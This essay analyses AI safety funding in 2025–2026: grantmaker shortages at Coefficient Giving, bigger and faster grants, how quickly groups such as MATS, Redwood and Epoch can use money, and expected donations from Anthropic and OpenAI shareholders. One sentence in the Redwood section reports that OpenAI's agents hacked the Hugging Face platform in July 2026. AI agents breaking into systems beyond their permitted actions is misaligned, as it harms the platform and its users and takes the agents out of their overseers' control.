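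The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists about 109 AI safety staff at 11 funders in mid-2026, including 70 at Coefficient and 13 at Longview Philanthropy. It doesn't separate grantmakers from other staff, so its count is closer to Hazell's broader count. The table divides three totals by the low and high ends of his narrower range.

| Money | Per person, if 60 grantmakers | Per person, if 30 grantmakers |
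|---|---|---|
| 2025, all listed funders: about $550 million | $9 million | $18 million |
| 2026, Coefficient alone: $1 billion | $17 million | $33 million |
| 2026, all listed funders: about $1.8 billion | $30 million | $60 million |

The last row is the least reliable because it includes $250 million that the directory's compiler guessed the OpenAI Foundation would give, and it assumes that nobody hired any grantmakers during the year. Still, the money per grantmaker probably at least doubled in 2026. Hazell calculated from archived staff pages that Coefficient's programme staff for global catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or 26–36% a year. AI commitments doubled in 2025 and were set to nearly triple in 2026.

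A large amount of money per grantmaker does not prove that there are too few grantmakers, since one grantmaker can recommend a very large grant. Marcus Abramovitch, replying to Muehlhauser, instead estimated how many people each grantmaker serves. He assumed that there were about 1,400 full-time AI safety workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organisation employs ten people, each grantmaker has fewer than three organisations to look after. Many of the 1,400 also work for companies or governments and need no grants.

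A grantmaker at Coefficient answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio was beside the point, because much of the job was bringing in people who did not yet work on AI safety. Abramovitch was not persuaded, and thought that if money was plentiful and projects were scarce, some grantmakers should perhaps leave to run projects themselves. His arithmetic does seem to show that 50 people could keep up with the existing organisations, so any shortage of grantmakers would have to come from the work of finding or creating new organisations.

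Coefficient planned to add about 70 staff across all its causes in 2026, and its spring hiring round sought at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists for AI and biosecurity. It extended the deadline by a week because too few people had applied. More than 1,500 people eventually applied, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted. Muehlhauser wrote that such rounds routinely produce fewer hires than planned, because Coefficient won't hire anyone below its standard and managers have little time to spare. Open Philanthropy had the same difficulty in 2018.

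Several readers thought this standard was hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's warning that one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. He expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. If a year's delay costs a tenth of the money's value, leaving that job empty costs $3 million. A weak hire who wasted more than $3 million would do more damage, even before counting the manager's time. So a high standard can make sense, but the same calculation also makes an unfilled job look less disastrous than the appeal implied.

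### Why the governance call closed

Coefficient had hoped to keep its call for AI governance proposals open indefinitely, though it warned applicants that it might have to pause the call if it lacked the staff to evaluate proposals. It closed the call on 25 January 2026 because, according to its *Request for Proposals*, it wanted more of its staff to look for important gaps and fill them. In May Muehlhauser wrote that his team would rather have had enough people to do that and keep the call open.

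Applying to the call took fairly little work. Applicants spent about an hour on a first form, and most heard back within a week. Those who passed spent another two to six hours on a full proposal. First grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

But it was badly suited to producing the new projects the team now wanted most. Coefficient had generally discouraged applications to start new organisations with broad aims. Muehlhauser's team believed that dozens of new projects should exist and had not received good applications for many of them, so creating them would take active grantmaking. His examples included a credible scorecard for AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and ways to check whether countries or companies are keeping an agreement about AI.

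Switching from open calls to starting organisations can reduce how much money a team moves at first, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a team has 8,000 working hours a year. If a grant from an open call takes 80 hours and averages $1 million, the team can make 100 and move $100 million. If starting an organisation takes 800 hours and begins with $3 million, the team can start ten and move only $30 million. Two years later, perhaps five of the ten survive and can each use $20 million a year. Renewing those five might take 400 hours and would move $100 million.

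Grantees from an open call can grow too, so the switch makes sense only if organisations designed around a gap do better than those whose founders came forward. Berger and Muehlhauser both believe the designed organisations often do better, but neither gave figures others could check.

Coefficient Giving's experience with technical research suggests the opposite. Coefficient was ready to spend much more than the planned $40 million on its 2025 call if the applications were good enough. The call helped it more than triple its giving for technical safety that year, to $157 million across more than 200 grants. Universities already employed many researchers who could switch to the subjects listed in the call, whereas governance had no comparable supply of people ready to build an auditing firm or a scorecard.

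The closure most hurt people with sound, modest proposals and no contacts. Hazell recalled that even while the call was open, he regularly saw proposals that might have been good enough wait too long or get refused because nobody had time to evaluate them. In the autumn of 2026, Hazell's current employer, Astralis Foundation, opened a smaller call for proposals on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. It planned to give about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, according to its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*.

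Groups that organise public campaigns gained little from either call. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, described them as very underfunded compared with the rest of the field and wrote that more money would help within weeks. Gates had founded such a group, and the organisations wrote most of their own descriptions, so the account comes from interested parties. It still suggests that some groups needed money at a time when the largest funder had too few staff. Reopening the governance call would not necessarily help them, because all six of its subjects were types of research or policy design.

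### Scott Alexander's objection

The most popular reply to Muehlhauser's appeal came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He did not understand why millions of dollars would go unspent when he could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He listed Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, but said he had not thought the list through. The first three study or test AI systems, MATS trains researchers and Tarbell supports journalism about AI.

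He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose temporary evaluators direct millions of dollars to organisations like these after a month or two of part-time work. He argued that Coefficient could copy this method if it works, and that if judging grants is too difficult for these evaluators, the fund may be doing harm and ought to stop.

Muehlhauser would not discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good one might still need money.

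| Why a good grantee might lack money | What would help |
|---|---|
| It wants to rely less on Coefficient, and money from other funders is scarcer | More giving by other funders |
| It could use the money well, but not well enough to pass Coefficient's funding bar | A lower bar |
| It has found new uses for money since its last grant, and staff can't re-examine every grantee every few months | More staff, or a quick way to add to existing grants |
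| It is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or a larger grant | More staff |

He added that some gaps might not exist, because Alexander might not have heard about a recent grant. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the previous year, though perhaps not on the scale Alexander had in mind.

The reply convincingly explains how a good group can be short of money, but two of the reasons it gives, a wish for independence and a high funding bar, would leave gaps even if Coefficient had twice as many grantmakers. Muehlhauser did not say how common each reason was, so readers could not tell how much of the problem came from a shortage of staff.

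Asked about the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he said he expected most of his new hires' time to go into planning strategy and starting organisations, whereas the fund mainly responds to applications. This resolves much of Alexander's puzzle, because part-time evaluators can choose among established groups fairly quickly even if Coefficient is short of people who can spend months finding a founder. It also means the appeal was mainly for people to plan strategy and start organisations, rather than to assess applications.

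Alexander's five suggestions would have cost $50 million, about 5% of what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026, and would have taken very little staff time. One commenter made a cheaper suggestion, that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of the four reasons applied to each applicant. An evaluator would want to know whether Coefficient had rejected a group or just hadn't considered it yet.

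### Bigger grants and fewer approvals

Over the following months, Coefficient Giving did much of what Alexander's argument implied and gave well-known groups far more money. Most of the grants above $20 million it had ever made for catastrophic risks came in the first part of 2026. Redwood Research had received about $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW, and less than a year later Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for its next two years. Epoch's $68 million was more than double the support it had received over the previous four years.

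The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new organisation, which works on rigorous methods of alignment. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported in July that the group had existed only since June when it announced the grant. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much compute it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation, while complex commitments had usually taken four to six months.

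The grants to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch total about $298 million. Giving away the same sum in $2 million grants would take 149 separate investigations. A funder short of grantmakers can therefore still spend a great deal by making very large grants, and this probably contributed more than hiring did to the 2026 total.

Coefficient shortened its investigations and let the grantmakers closest to a subject make more of the decisions, usually with one further approval. It approved a $10 million grant to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, 12 days after first contact. The grant is for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The technical team had already changed its approval process for the 2025 call, and in spring 2026 two staff members led a project to speed up Coefficient's grantmaking.

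In September, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people who want to start ambitious AI safety projects. Coefficient especially hopes to attract staff from the leading AI companies. An open call could save grantmakers some of the time they spend looking for founders, though somebody still has to judge the people who respond and help them begin.

### What speed may have cost

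Some good grants are possible only if made quickly. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and wanted to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and she thought they would probably not have gone ahead if Coefficient had moved more slowly.

But removing an approval step also removes a chance to catch mistakes. Suppose $1 billion of proposals reach the final stage and 10% of the money would go to bad projects. If each reviewer independently catches half of these, one review lets through $50 million of bad projects and a second cuts that to $25 million, saving $25 million. If the second review takes a month, and each month of delay costs good projects 2% of their value, the delay costs about $18 million, so the second review is narrowly worth keeping. If only 2% of the money would go to bad projects,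 the second review would save $5 million and cost almost $20 million.

Coefficient's decision to cut the most steps for grants clearly above its bar therefore looks sensible, provided that staff can recognise them. An extra review is worth more when a bad grant could do harm beyond wasting money. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that caused a political backlash, and others said they regretted funding poor research that discredited a promising idea.

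Hazell said in June 2026 that funders across the field were investigating proposals less thoroughly than a year earlier, though he stressed that this was only his impression. He was replying to a reader who had asked why funders didn't accept less rigour instead of hiring more people. One grantmaker described his job to 80,000 Hours as looking for the quickest reason to reject a proposal. This leaves him more time for the best proposals, but he may stop investigating at the first bad sign.

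Very large grants carry a different risk. Under the governance call, new grantees usually received at most a few million dollars at first, and more after they showed results. Resolution's base grant is at least 27 times as large as those typical first grants, and Coefficient is its only funder for now, so no other funder has independently decided to support it. The conditions on the last $52 million offer some protection, but they mostly test whether Resolution can hire people and use computers, and it could meet them without making progress on alignment.

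Nobody yet knows whether the faster process has led to worse grants. Coefficient could investigate by comparing the share of its 2025 technical grants that staff now regard as mistakes with the share for earlier years. The 2025 grants suit this comparison because there are more than 200 of them and many will soon come up for renewal.

### Witnesses who were hiring

Most of the people who described the shortage had a reason to stress it. Muehlhauser's post was a job advertisement, and so was the spring post in which Coefficient called people its "biggest bottleneck". Hazell had left Coefficient but was about to join another funder, and he was encouraging readers to become grantmakers. 80,000 Hours heard the same complaint from other, unnamed major funders. It also discloses that Coefficient is its main funder and used to employ the guide's author.

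The funders could still be right, and only they could see the backlog. Their actions are better evidence than their job advertisements. Coefficient closed a call that it had wanted to keep open, which suggests it was short of staff. FAR AI, which received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to support outside researchers, considered only people whom established experts had nominated, because it could not evaluate anyone else. It gave that reason on a page for applicants, where it was not trying to recruit staff.

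There is also good evidence that Coefficient's main donor was not short of money. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced on 30 November 2026 that Good Ventures and Coefficient would give another $3.5 billion through GiveWell. GiveWell employs its own researchers, so Coefficient can move billions of dollars to global health with little work by its own staff. AI safety has no evaluator of that size. Berger was also sceptical that paying another organisation to choose grants saves much effort overall, because somebody there still has to do the work.

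The most useful evidence that a staff shortage was not the only problem came from inside Open Philanthropy. Peter Favaloro, who was building a new technical team there before the 2025 call, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back technical grants. But when his colleagues looked for what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. More staff to review proposals would not have produced more such projects. More staff to invite proposals might have, and the response to the 2025 call suggests that inviting them did.

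Aaron Scher, commenting on Muehlhauser's post in July 2026, thought Coefficient had plenty of money and too few strong applicants, so the value of another grantmaker depended mostly on whether funders could create good organisations themselves. He expected that to be very hard and had seen no evidence that justified confidence. Grantmakers offer encouraging examples, but only a few. Hazell, for instance, used advice and a grant to persuade a policy institute to start a fellowship it had already considered.

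Coefficient could answer much of this without naming any applicant by publishing how many proposals it refuses for lack of time, how long the others wait for a decision, and how many of the organisations it helped start are still running after three years.

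## How fast organisations can put new money to use

Even a funder with enough grantmakers can't make its grantees grow immediately. An organisation that receives $5 million still has to find people, decide what they should work on and put somebody in charge of them. Each of these steps can take longer than the funder's investigation into the grant.

### Supervisors, managers and pay

In late 2025 the training programme MATS interviewed 23 people who hire, lead research or fund work in AI safety, mostly about technical work. The interviewees said there were plenty of able junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. A senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the quality of their work falls, and an organisation that hires too quickly can overwhelm its senior staff.

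Suppose a group has four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. Once it has 12 juniors, another $2 million would pay for several more, but nobody would have time to check their experiments. Such groups look for people who need little supervision, but every other group wants the same people. They also rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust, much as grantmakers did in 2019, because a bad hire uses up supervision they can't spare. Some interviewees said that a three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether someone could work independently.

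MATS had an interest in these findings, since it runs such fellowships and was asking for donations, and it described them as impressions rather than measurements. It also reported that some large organisations were an exception, because their senior staff had time to supervise more people but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them from hiring.

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) reports that technical groups also struggle to find executives and research managers. Research managers need some knowledge of the field and experience managing people, and most people who care about AI safety would rather do research. But good research managers don't have to be great researchers, and 80,000 Hours suggests recruiting project managers and executive coaches. This seems one of the easier shortages to fix with money, because other industries employ many such people.

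Money is less help when organisations compete with AI companies for staff. Coefficient Giving found that some people it wanted to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company, and thought they would do about as much good there. It did not plan to match those offers, but it was considering higher pay for its own staff and expected to help other AI safety groups raise theirs. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that government AI safety institutes had also had trouble keeping staff. A researcher who moves to a company's safety team may still do useful work, but the old employer has to find a replacement.

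### How many people work in the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in September 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work, which includes policy research, government bodies and advocacy. The 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. The 2025 figures come from searching for organisations with the help of an AI research tool, visiting their websites and estimating how many staff worked on AI safety.

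| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Active organisations listed | 68 | 45 |
| Full-time equivalents | 620 | 489 |
| Of whom at large AI companies or in British, EU and US government bodies | About 140 | About 105 |
| Largest single entry | UK AI Security Institute, 50 | European AI Office, 50 |

Companies and governments pay the people in the last two rows, so at most about 480 technical and 385 non-technical staff on the lists could depend on grants.

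Some of the mistakes in the lists cancel out. The training group Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40, and a researcher at one Cambridge centre guessed that only a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. But the lists omit Anthropic's policy staff and many academics who study safety without calling it that. One academic noted that the lists also include some staff who don't work on AI safety, but expected the omissions to outweigh them and suggested looking at Chinese research institutes. The totals are therefore closer to a count of people at well-known AI safety organisations than of everyone in the field.

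A curve fitted to the technical list gives workforce growth of 21% a year, and doubling since 2022 implies 26%. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments doubled in 2025 and were set to nearly triple in 2026. Unless hiring sped up sharply, most of the new money had to pay for something other than extra staff at these organisations, such as compute, higher salaries or work in later years.

Non-technical work probably grew less than the fivefold rise in the estimates. Organisations founded since the start of 2023 employ 195 of the 489 people, including 85 at the British, EU and American government bodies. The other 294 work at organisations that already existed in 2022, when the estimate for the whole category was 100. Those organisations may have tripled in size, but the earlier estimate may also have been too low or based on a narrower definition.

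### MATS, from five fellows to 120

Berger uses MATS to show how much a small early grant can achieve. He says Open Philanthropy first funded the programme in 2019 with a $250,000 grant, when it was some students' side project, and that it now trains cohorts of about 100 people.

Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* describes the December 2019 grant as funding for student research and a speaker series run by two Stanford academics who taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction". It does not mention alignment training. Open Philanthropy later gave another $1.5 million over two years to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative for similar work by the same two academics.

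The alignment programme began in late 2021, nearly two years after the first grant. SERI asked mentors on an introductory course to recommend promising participants, then paid those it chose to spend ten hours a week on a six-week trial. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was the programme's only mentor. Each participant explained and extended an existing piece of research, and Hubinger used the results to decide who would go on to two months of original work. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and Open Philanthropy gave it $195,000.

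The table shows the programme's growth from there. The fellow and mentor numbers come from MATS's *Summer 2022*, *Winter 2023* and *Summer 2026*. The grant figures for the second and third cohorts come from Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* and a later Open Philanthropy announcement.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor | Open Philanthropy's grants |
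|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, from late 2021 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 | $0.2 million |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 | $1.0 million |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 | $1.5 million |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 | – |

MATS grew from five fellows to 58 in about a year, then took more than three years to double in size. Between the summers of 2022 and 2026, its fellows increased about fourfold and its mentors fourteenfold. MATS could find so many mentors because most of them already had jobs at places like Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, and needed to give only part of their time. A laboratory that wants its own senior researchers usually has to hire them away from another employer.

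None of these grants was large. Even the sixth and seventh cohorts together received only about $3.4 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research MATS Program 6.0 7.0*. More money in 2020 would probably not have produced 120 fellows by 2022, because nobody had yet designed the programme and few people could have taught in it.

The graduates took longer to become useful to others. Marius Hobbhahn, a fellow in the winter of 2022–23, later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models and had about 19 staff by September 2025, almost six years after the first Stanford grant. Since late 2021, MATS has supported more than 500 researchers, and its alumni have started at least 30 organisations or research teams. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, it opened its first track for founders and people who build up the field that autumn.

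Berger, whose wife works at MATS, reported in March 2026 that over 80% of alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security. MATS has since put the figure at 75% for everyone who took part before 2026. The drop may only mean that recent graduates have had less time to find jobs. Neither figure shows how many would have joined the field anyway. MATS accepts 4–7% of applicants, so it presumably chooses many people who could have entered the field another way.

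### What money can buy quickly

A technical group can spend more on compute within days if its researchers have experiments ready to run. MATS now offers each fellow $24,000 for compute, more than the $19,200 stipend. At that rate, compute for 120 fellows costs $2.9 million.

Higher pay also uses up money fast. A laboratory that raises 20 researchers from $300,000 to $450,000 a year spends another $3 million a year without hiring anyone. If three senior researchers stay who would otherwise have left, keeping each one costs $1 million a year. That may be a good price if each supervises several people, but it maintains the laboratory's capacity rather than increasing it. And if every safety group does the same, they spend much of the money outbidding one another.

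Compute may also increasingly replace junior staff. Many of the organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI agents took over more coding and experiments. Senior engineers got more from these tools because they could recognise badly designed code, which juniors often accepted. Money spent on AI agents would therefore let an experienced researcher do more without supervising more people, though someone still has to check the agents' work. Berger saw another obstacle in the large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety and a plan that a funder could pay for.

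Policy groups have fewer such options. The people MATS interviewed about governance said many technically strong candidates did not understand how agencies and legislatures work. Much of what those candidates lacked, such as a sense of political timing or the ability to work with people who disagree, came only from experience in or around government. An adviser also needs officials who trust them enough to talk to them. Earning that trust takes years, however much money the group has, and the group usually loses those relationships when the adviser leaves.

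A policy group that lacks relationships with policymakers can hire someone who already has them, such as a former congressional aide. That person may still need months to learn enough about AI to give sound advice, and sending them to meetings unprepared could damage the group's reputation. The MATS study included few governance interviews, so it provides little evidence of how often groups face this problem.

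Some policy work can expand quickly. A group can commission a poll, pay a law firm to draft a bill or buy advertising within weeks, and the campaign groups that Gates described in 2026 said they could use money almost at once. Expansion is slow mainly when the work depends on officials trusting a particular person.

### Redwood Research and Epoch AI

Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Epoch AI provides $68 million over three years, or about $22.7 million a year. That is more than 2.6 times the yearly rate of the previous four years, when support totalled less than $34 million, or under $8.5 million a year. According to Coefficient Giving, Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, expanding its work on benchmarks and data, and adding programmes on the economics of AI.

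Epoch had about 25 staff, according to the September 2025 lists. If tripling its capacity means growing to 75 people, the grant provides about $300,000 a year per person, which is plausible for salaries, overheads and some computing. Epoch would have to hire 50 people and enough managers to organise them.

Redwood Research's two-year grant of more than $70 million is worth at least $35 million a year, but the same lists show only ten staff. Even if that count is far too low, Redwood would struggle to spend all the money on salaries. If it grew to 30 people who each cost $500,000 a year, it would spend $15 million on them and have $20 million left each year, mostly for compute. Coefficient has not published a breakdown, so the real division may be quite different.

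Redwood's senior researchers also have other demands on their time. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct an independent investigation. Funders hope to make this kind of outside scrutiny possible, but it takes time that senior researchers could otherwise spend training new colleagues.

### GiveWell more than doubles its grants

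GiveWell's experience suggests that a lack of able people does not set a fixed limit on how much money a field can use, and that the prospect of more money can raise that limit. GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reported in July that GiveWell had already committed over $400 million that year and expected the total to approach or exceed $1 billion. Coefficient Giving had just raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion.

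Lower standards explain only part of the increase. GiveWell cut its threshold from eight times its benchmark to six and estimated that this would add about $90 million in grants, around 15% of the roughly $580 million rise. It was also making larger grants and had more researchers looking for them.

But GiveWell had expanded its research team from 38 people to 79 over the previous two years, so much of the new capacity existed before the billion dollars arrived. The forecast also does not show what the grants will achieve. Coefficient expects the additional money to achieve less per dollar, and has halved the cost-effectiveness it requires from its global health grants.

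AI safety probably could not grow in the same way. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) notes that direct delivery of health programmes scales more readily than advocacy or scientific research. For example, $6.3 million will pay Helen Keller International to give infants in Burkina Faso an antibiotic during campaigns that already distribute vitamin A. A large trial has tested the treatment, so the charity can use more money to buy more doses and reach more children. AI safety funders cannot simply buy another research organisation like Redwood Research.

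New organisations take time to reach scale, even in global health. *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes Coefficient's Launchpad Funds programme, which offers up to two years of funding to plan a new fund and up to three years to begin operating it at scale. Coefficient is looking for funds that could eventually use $100 million or more from other donors.

GiveWell's staff looked for larger opportunities when they expected a larger budget, and this part of its experience may carry over to AI safety. Coefficient's 2025 call for technical research had a similar effect on university researchers.

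### Whether money is worth more now

Coefficient argues that "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years", because organisations take a long time to grow. It expects other donors to give much more in the future, and wants organisations to be large enough by then to use the money.

Suppose an organisation has 20 staff, each costing $300,000 a year, and can grow by at most 40% a year without its work getting worse. The table compares growing immediately with waiting two years.

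| Year | Staff if it grows now | Staff if it waits two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 28 | 20 |
| 3 | 39 | 20 |
| 4 | 55 | 28 |
| 5 | 77 | 39 |

Growing now costs an extra $16.2 million over years 2 to 4 and pays for 54 more person-years of work. In year 5 the organisation can employ 38 more people than if it had waited, and spend another $11.4 million a year. If the additional work is worth 80 cents for every dollar it costs, the net cost of building the larger organisation is about $3.2 million. Expanding early can therefore make sense even when the next hire is slightly below the funding bar, which is the opposite of the 2021 case for saving.

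If the donors never appear, the organisation has to dismiss dozens of people in year 5, or Coefficient has to keep paying them. Coefficient acknowledges this risk, and thinks future funding is as likely to be much larger than it expects as to be low or zero. *What if the third wave is a puddle* grants that many of the preparations may be worthwhile anyway, but warns that charities are planning for more money than may arrive and compares the mood to a bubble. *The Absorption Problem* doubts the most optimistic forecasts of giving, but also argues that most charities could not quickly put much more money to good use. If that is right, waiting for the money before expanding would also be a mistake.

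A funder also can't add up the growth each organisation could manage. If the supply of experienced staff grows by about 25% a year, the groups cannot all grow by 40%, and some will grow by taking people from others. Funding more research managers and training programmes would help. Giving every laboratory a larger hiring budget at once might mostly raise salaries.

The argument is weaker for compute, which an organisation can buy whenever it has the money. Paying for it early makes sense if the results are needed soon, but it doesn't make the organisation better at spending money two years later.

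In 2025 Coefficient started a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. That possibility is a reason to spend quickly, but also to avoid projects that mature slowly. A training programme that takes six years to produce its own mentors and founders could finish too late, while more compute for an existing laboratory might help within months.

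## Late 2026: the expected donations from Anthropic and OpenAI wealth

The larger donors Coefficient expects mostly hold shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each and a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its founders and staff had already promised to give away a lot of stock, and the sale gave that stock a market price. None of the pledges reserves a portion for AI safety.

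### Pledges, commitments and cash

The table values Anthropic's stock at the offer price and OpenAI's at its October valuation.

| Source of money | Approximate value | How firm it is | What can be given soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion | A voluntary pledge they can revoke | Little stock, since they can't sell for up to a year |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Committed by the company, subject to stockholders' approval | Whatever Anthropic decides |
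| Anthropic employees | $20 billion | Pledged | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matches for employees | $46 billion | Depends on the employees' gifts | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion | The foundation already owns the shares | $1 billion pledged for 2026 |

Anthropic's founders have each pledged 80% of their equity, valued at $112 billion in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that the pledges were voluntary and revocable, with their timing and recipients still uncertain.

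A company the founders own together has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each founder remains a member as long as they keep 2% of the shares they held at the offering. They could give away the other 98% and still help decide how those votes are cast, so they have one less reason than most founders to hold on to their stock.

A founder can also keep the pledge by giving to a donor-advised fund, which may not pass the money to a working charity for years. Private foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets annually, but donor-advised funds have no such minimum, even though the donor gets the tax deduction immediately (Fortune, 2026).

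Funding for the Public Benefit Fund is more certain because Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to it. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company's board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the board added shares after the first such rise, the fund would own 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, so its stake would be worth 2.1 times the original.

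But Anthropic owns the fund outright and has not committed it to AI safety. The main example it gave of the fund's possible uses was helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic said it keeps its own safety research inside the company because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit.

About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in the matching programme. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, the company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each share pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated the pledges at $23 billion and the matches at $53 billion when the shares traded near $95. At the offer price, pledges and matches together average roughly $25 million per participant, though early employees probably account for most of the total. Weinberg,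 in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, noted that Anthropic had already told prospective investors about a non-cash expense for its charitable giving, which suggests that part of the giving was more than an intention.

The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). It has no minimum payout. The nonprofit gave away $7.5 million in the year before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to Mentat's *A $130B nonprofit that gave away $7.5M*. It has pledged $1 billion for 2026, which is less than 1% of the value of its stake, and $25 billion over the long term.

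Only some of that is for AI safety. Berger told Smith that "AI resilience", roughly society's ability to withstand harm from AI, was one of the foundation's big areas and overlapped with Coefficient's work. The foundation also hired one of Berger's colleagues to lead its work on using AI against disease. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s guess of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 would be a quarter of the year's pledge.

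### What donors can spend before spring

The founders do have some cash, since each sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering for roughly $280 million. Together they received nearly $2 billion before tax, almost twice what Coefficient was on track to commit to AI safety in 2026. The US Treasury Secretary announced the first planned gift, saying one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children.

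Anthropic itself has promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco. None of these commitments is mainly for AI safety.

Employees and other insiders, apart from the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares as soon as trading began, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the later releases for all holders: up to 303 million shares each on 15 December and 5 January, 353 million each on 19 January and 2 February, and 1.7 billion shortly after the company reports its annual results. Many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their stock until spring. An AI safety group that expects their money should probably not count on much of it before the second half of 2027,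 because donors will also need time to decide where to give.

### Where the $37 billion a year comes from

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, published the estimate that most people in philanthropy now quote. As TNW explains, Ransohoff put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion and assumed that they would give away 10% a year:

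$370 billion × 10% = $37 billion a year

Ransohoff made the estimate before Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund. In the table above, the same three groups have about $308 billion, including matches, which would give $31 billion a year. The fund brings the total to $378 billion, so the original figure still looks reasonable as an estimate of assets.

The payout rate is less certain. $370 billion would provide $18.5 billion a year at the 5% required of private foundations, but only $3.7 billion at 1%, which is slightly above the OpenAI Foundation's current rate. A donor who gives away 10% of the original sum every year and earns 5% on the rest would run out of money in about 14 years. Few rich people have given that fast. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that not many technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", but thought that the sense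 of danger and promise around AI might make these donors give faster. The head of Daffy, which runs donor-advised funds for Anthropic's staff, expected faster giving, though he has a business interest in saying so.

Berger's figure of about $40 billion a year assumes that donors spend as fast as Ransohoff modelled, so it does not independently confirm Ransohoff's estimate. He compared it to four or five Gates Foundations but noted that it would be less than 10% of all American giving. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* repeats Ransohoff's comparison with 5,000 organisations like the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

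Other causes are already competing for the money. Over the summer the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) series proposed spending it on vaccination, maternal health and other global health work. Animal welfare groups also expect new support. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the founders' pledge in an essay that warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", so even a founder who worries about AI may decide to put reducing inequality first.

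### How many grantmakers the money would need

The table estimates how many extra grantmakers AI safety would need if these donors added $1 billion, $5 billion or $10 billion a year to its current funding. It divides the new money by the amount each grantmaker can move in a year, using either $30 million, which Muehlhauser expected a new hire to exceed in the first year, or $100 million, which would require much larger grants or much less work on each grant.

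| New money for AI safety each year | Share of $37 billion | Extra grantmakers at $30 million each | Extra grantmakers at $100 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3% | 33 | 10 |
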